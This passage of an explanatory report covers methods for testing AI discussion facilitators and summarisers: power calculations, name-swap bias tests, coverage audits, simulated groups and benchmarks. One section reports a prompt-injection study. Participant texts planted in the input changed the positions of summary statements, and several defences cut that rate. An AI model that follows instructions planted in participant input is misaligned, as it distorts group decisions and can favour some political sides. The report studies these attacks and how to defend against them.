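| Private facts shared | Set a task with hidden facts and a known best answer | Facts that never reach the group | Effects on questions without a correct answer |
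| Useful messages | Withhold some messages at random | The immediate effect of a message | Effects that build up over a discussion |

### Groups without a mediator

To test whether a mediator steers decisions, researchers randomly assign some groups to decide without it and compare the results. If the task has a known best answer, as in Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment, they can also tell whether the mediator improved the decision. If the question is about values, they can tell only that the mediator changed the decision.

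This test needs many groups, because each group counts as only one observation. If every group decides both with and without the mediator, the number of groups required is:

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the average difference between the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across groups. The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold, and z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists.

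In the second charity experiment, the researchers wanted 80% power to detect an effect of 0.19 on agreement. They planned two comparisons, one for each facilitator, so they halved the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. This gives z₁ = 2.241 and z₂ = 0.842:

(2.241 + 0.842)² / 0.19² = 263.3, or 264 groups

They recruited 796 people, enough for 265 groups, but excluded every group in which somebody dropped out. That left 225 groups and reduced statistical power to about 73%. In the first experiment, the sample-size formula required 86 groups, but only 68 finished. Anyone planning a similar test should therefore recruit about a quarter more groups than the formula requires.

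Steering towards one option can be much harder to detect. Each group discussed each charity only once, so no group could serve as its own comparison. For an effect of the same standardised size, the formula becomes 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d², which gives about 527 groups in each condition. The experiment had about 75 in each, so it had 80% power only for effects of around 0.5 or larger. A test of this size could miss a smaller steering effect.

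Comparing averages can also miss steering. A facilitator might always strengthen the first proposal. If half the groups start with one option and half with the other, the average decision stays the same even though the facilitator has changed many groups' decisions. Testers can check for this by comparing groups by who spoke first and what that person proposed.

### The same discussion with names exchanged

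Favouritism is easier to test, because software can process the same discussion many times. In the promotion meeting, testers could swap the junior's name with a senior's throughout the transcript, then have the software summarise both versions repeatedly. A fair summariser would include the objection equally often under either name.

Testers can't conclude much from one pair of summaries, because the wording varies each time. Suppose they produce 20 summaries of each version, and the objection appears in 18 when it carries the senior's name and in 11 when it carries the junior's. If the name had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time.

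Testers can also change the order of the contributions. For the Habermas Machine, the researchers shuffled each set of opinions into about 20 orders, according to Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

Testers would exchange the sides by rewriting the discussion so that the three seniors support the ambitious candidate and the junior supports the safe one. If the summary includes a lone objection only when it supports the safe candidate, the mediator is probably biased towards that candidate. But the rewritten arguments have to be about as strong as the originals, which is hard to ensure.

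A summariser that drops every objection raised by only one person would pass all these tests, because it does so no matter who objects. The tests are also less informative about live facilitation. A different message from the facilitator would have changed what people said next, so a replayed transcript can test only one message at a time.

### An audit of one summary

Suppose a discussion contains 40 distinct opinions, and readers check which ones appear in the summary. Counting majority and minority opinions separately can show whether the summariser drops lone objections.

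| | Opinions | In the summary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Minority | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All | 40 | 33 | 82.5% |

The overall figure hides the gap because three quarters of the opinions come from the majority. A summary with all 30 majority opinions and only three minority ones would also score 82.5%.

The summary missed seven of the 40 opinions, four of them from the minority. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that at least four of the seven would come from the minority if the summariser missed opinions at random. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose seven opinions out of 40, and 968,640 of them include at least four minority opinions, so the probability is about 0.052.

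This test is one-sided because it counts only gaps that disadvantage the minority. The result is just above the usual threshold of 0.05 and depends heavily on the readers' judgement. If they decided that a vague sentence covered one more minority opinion, the probability would rise to 0.15. One summary therefore can't settle whether the summariser neglects minorities.

A second discussion with the same counts would lower the combined probability to about 0.005. But this calculation treats every missed opinion as independent, and a model that leaves out one topic may miss several opinions at once. It is safer to treat each summary as one observation and apply the formula for paired comparisons to the gap between majority and minority coverage.

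If the gap averages 30 percentage points with a standard deviation of 30, the effect size d is 1, and testers would need at least 8 summaries, each of a different discussion, for 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the gap averages 10 points with the same standard deviation, they would need about 71.

People should do at least some of the checking, since the automated judge trained on DeliberationBank was much less accurate on new topics. Two people should check some of the same material independently. Córdova and colleagues did this for 22% of their transcripts when classifying messages by purpose. Agreement between the two people ranged from 0.66 to 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

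Testers could also use Chooi and colleagues' measure of distance from common ground to calculate how close any coalition comes to blocking a group statement.

### Records, surveys and withheld messages

Comparing records of speech with surveys can expose an illusion of inclusion, in which members feel heard although turns are no more equal. It can also show that turns have become more equal but a junior member still feels unheard, perhaps because the others let her speak without responding.

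Survey averages can hide one person's bad experience. Three members who rate feeling heard at 4, 4 and 4 have the same average as three who rate it at 5, 5 and 2. *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, a Google DeepMind project, therefore also measures how much ratings differ within each group. It records people's expectations of an AI facilitator beforehand, because enthusiasts may rate any facilitator more highly.

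Transcripts can reveal changes that participants might not notice. Córdova and colleagues classified all 3,655 messages that participants wrote in their experiment. Groups whose members had private facilitators repeated facts already known to the whole group about half as often as groups without AI. That comparison adjusts for how many messages each group wrote and how many different facts it discussed.

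Developers can test individual messages by withholding some at random, as Stanford's platform does with its nudges. They can then compare similar moments in real discussions with and without a message, even in a product people already use.

But by the time the software withholds a message, the mediator's earlier messages have already shaped the discussion. Members may have learned to wait for a prompt, and withholding a few prompts wouldn't reveal this. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* warns that judging each decision separately can also reward silence without considering how prolonged silence affects people. The test should therefore also include some groups that work without the mediator throughout.

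### Participants who plant instructions

A mediator that treats honest participants fairly may still follow instructions hidden in a contribution. Gudiño-Rosero tested this on seven current or recent language models, most of them small, using opinions from the Habermas Machine's UK experiments. The tests didn't include the Habermas Machine itself.

Each test replaced one of a group's three to six opinions with a planted text and checked whether the statement's overall position (for, against or undecided) changed. Undecided statements were the most likely to change. When the planted text supported the policy, 79% of undecided statements changed to support, compared with 58% of statements that had been against it. Removing a real opinion may explain part of this, because it can change the balance in an evenly divided group.

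In nearly all the models, planted texts changed the statement more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than when they favoured those of left-wing pro-independence parties. This weakness may therefore help some political groups more than others, even though anyone can exploit it.

Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Statements with a changed position |
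|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A reasoning model detects and removes planted texts | 47.7% |
| The system also reduces each opinion to a position and reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the writing model to count positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions. Nearly half the statements still changed, so most of those changes can't have come from the model following a planted text. More likely, this small model often misjudged the balance of the remaining opinions, which would also explain why training it to count them helped most.

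The full set of defences changed the position of about 15% of statements even when nobody had planted anything. Some of these changes may have been corrections, since the undefended model could also misstate the majority's view. A group could check by comparing the statement with the original opinions.

These results cover a limited range of simple attacks. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and learn to avoid it. Testers should therefore repeat the test whenever the model or its defences change, and people should compare the final statement with what members wrote.

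### Replacing people with simulations

Testing with people is expensive. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* paid 894 people in 298 groups $15 each, or about $13,400 before bonuses. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) estimates that running 771 simulated groups through three experiments costs about $980.

The saving is useful only if simulated groups behave like human ones. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, September 2026) tested this by replaying 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle. People had to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. Each simulated member started with the answer a real participant had given before the discussion.

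The simulations used one DeepSeek model in two modes, standard and reasoning. For the 45 groups where every human participant had spoken, all members gave the same final answer in 51% of the human groups, 85% of the standard-mode simulations and 96% of the reasoning-mode simulations.

When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 99% of groups in the reasoning mode still reached agreement, but 74% of all groups in that mode agreed on a wrong answer.

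About 20% of the human participants never posted a message, compared with 0.2% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulated participants to stay in their roles reduced agreement, but reminding them of their original answers on every turn didn't reduce it further.

A simulation like this is a poor test of whether a mediator protects dissent, because most of the disagreement disappears even without a mediator. It also can't test nudges to quiet members if nobody is quiet. And if 96% of groups agree without a mediator, adding one can't increase agreement much.

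Researchers can't simply subtract the excess agreement either. In a comparison using a Japanese classroom discussion about AI in hiring, the simulated groups converged less than the human ones. The comparison included only five groups, so this result is tentative, but it suggests that the error may change direction when a question has no correct answer.

Even a simulation that matches a human result may prove little. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from survey experiments. By a standard test, 58 were close enough to the human results to count as matches. For 42 of these, a prediction of no effect would also have passed, because the human effects were small.

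They also examined the three-city experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, in which the AI facilitator drew out 2.9 more facts. The human result is uncertain, so no independent simulation could pass the test with a margin below 1.33 facts. By the same method, a margin above about 4.2 facts would let a prediction of no effect pass. A match would be informative only if the researchers chose a margin between those two figures in advance.

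Simulations are still useful for finding software faults and comparing early designs cheaply. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) warns against using them to make claims about real teams without checking the results with people. Swapping names in a fixed transcript avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require simulating how a person would react.

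### Benchmarks for AI facilitators

Several recent benchmarks depend on simulated participants. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the participants. After each turn, GPT-4.1 estimated how much the participants agreed. The table shows the rise in agreement during the negotiation, in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations.

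| Participants' style | No mediator | Basic mediator | Mediator with social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The more elaborate mediator checked the conversation for problems such as misunderstandings and anger before it spoke. It seemed to help competing participants, but groups that avoided difficult topics gained less agreement with either mediator than without one. If the benchmark had not included groups without a mediator, it could have compared the two mediators but not shown whether a group needed one.

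GPT-4.1 also rated how intelligently the mediator dealt with problems. These ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with whether agreement then rose faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants may resist good advice, or that good mediation brings hidden disagreements into the open. Both explanations are plausible, but the ratings may also be a poor measure of how useful an intervention is.

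A mediator could improve its agreement score by persuading a junior member to drop a good objection. Benchmarks should therefore also record which objections remain after mediation and whether they appear in the final text.

*From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) uses a broader measure to evaluate mediators in online arguments. A language model scores each mediator from 1 to 10 against principles written for the specific conversation and checked by three people. The written principles make the standard easier to inspect, but the evaluation still relies on simulated users and an AI judge.

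In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) tested when a facilitator should speak by showing experts and six open language models short excerpts from online and spoken discussions. The experts usually preferred not to intervene, and the models intervened too readily by comparison.

This doesn't prove the experts were right. They specialised in computational social science, not professional facilitation, and saw only six comments at a time. Tsirmpas and colleagues didn't treat the experts' answers as the correct ones, because even experienced facilitators often disagree. A benchmark that scores a model by how closely it copies one facilitator could penalise equally good choices.

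*Learning to GUIDE the Group* compared an offline benchmark with live discussions. A language model derived 53 rules for facilitating discussions, negotiations and charity decisions from the conversations of 144 groups of three. An AI judge compared choices made using these rules with choices made using three prompts that the researchers had written, one for each task. The learned rules won 61.4% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The same judge had also guided the learning, so the rules may partly reflect its preferences.

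The researchers then tried the learned rules with 154 new groups. On a five-point scale, average ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42, and the facilitator wrote 29% fewer words. But task results did not improve. Under the learned rules, 83.8% of groups agreed unanimously on a charity, compared with 88.2% under the original prompts. In the negotiation, 76.8% reached a valid division of money, compared with 84.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

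The two sets of groups took part in separate studies, and the second set had lower expectations of AI facilitators from the start. The lower friction could therefore reflect differences between participants. Every group also had a facilitator, so the project can't show whether either version was better than none. Randomly assigning new groups to the learned rules, the original prompts or no facilitator would answer both questions.
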